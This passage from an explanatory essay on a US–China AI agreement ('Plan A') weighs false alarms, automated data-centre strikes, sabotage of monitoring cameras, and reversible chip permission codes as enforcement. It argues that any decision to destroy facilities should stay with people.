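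Governments may also be unwilling to sign such an agreement. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Part of the difficulty, Friedman explains, is that China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as a way of holding China down.

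### False alarms and automatic responses

Davidson suggests that governments could avoid hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres if they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the last chance to notice a mistake.

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, explains why mistakes are likely. Radar can show that a nuclear missile is on its way, and both sides know that it can, but there is no equivalent for an intelligence explosion. The essay compares the situation to a nuclear standoff in which the only evidence of a launch is the opinion of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. It adds that a government might use the power to destroy for other reasons. For example, China might use it if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

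The same essay criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the plan's example, the American and Chinese presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had considered more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this arrangement would be better than none.

In the previous section's invented example, 1,000 years of agreements produced 95 innocent expulsions and 10 breakouts. A system that destroyed data centres after every expulsion would be wrong nine times out of ten. By the earlier comparison, that policy would be worthwhile only if the destruction did less than about a tenth as much harm as a successful breakout.

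The penalty would change these numbers by discouraging expulsions. If it prevented four-fifths of the innocent ones and half of the breakouts, 19 innocent expulsions and five breakouts would remain, so about one alarm in five would be real. But the penalty would not discourage accidents. If cameras or data links also failed badly enough to trigger the system 20 times in 1,000 years, only five alarms in 44 would be real, which is hardly better than without the penalty. If the response were not automatic, officials could investigate such a failure and repair it.

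An outsider could also trigger the response on purpose. Iran blamed Israeli sabotage for the loss of camera data at Karaj in 2021. If any loss of monitoring triggered the response, a country that wanted two others to wreck each other's computers could bring that about by damaging the right cameras.

It therefore makes sense to automate only steps that governments can reverse, and to leave any decision to destroy something to people. Permission codes are better suited to this than bombs. If observers had to leave, their government could stop sending the codes that the chips need to run, and the chips would stand idle until the observers returned and checked what had happened. A false alarm would interrupt service for some days instead of destroying a data centre. As with snapback, the penalty would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it.

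Even a reversible shutdown could do serious harm once hospitals, banks and armies relied on AI. A government might also threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute, although its rival could respond by withholding its own codes. An agreement could reduce both problems by exempting some chips for essential services, as long as there were too few for a quick breakout.

The codes would also have to expire quickly. If each code kept the chips running for a week, a state that expelled observers just after receiving one could complete almost half of the 15-day breakout estimated for 2033, and all of the 14-hour breakout estimated for 2040. Codes that lasted only an hour would eliminate most of that extra running time, but a brief network failure could then shut down a country's data centres. With fewer chips, a breakout would take longer, so the codes could last long enough for someone to check whether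 the alarm was real.
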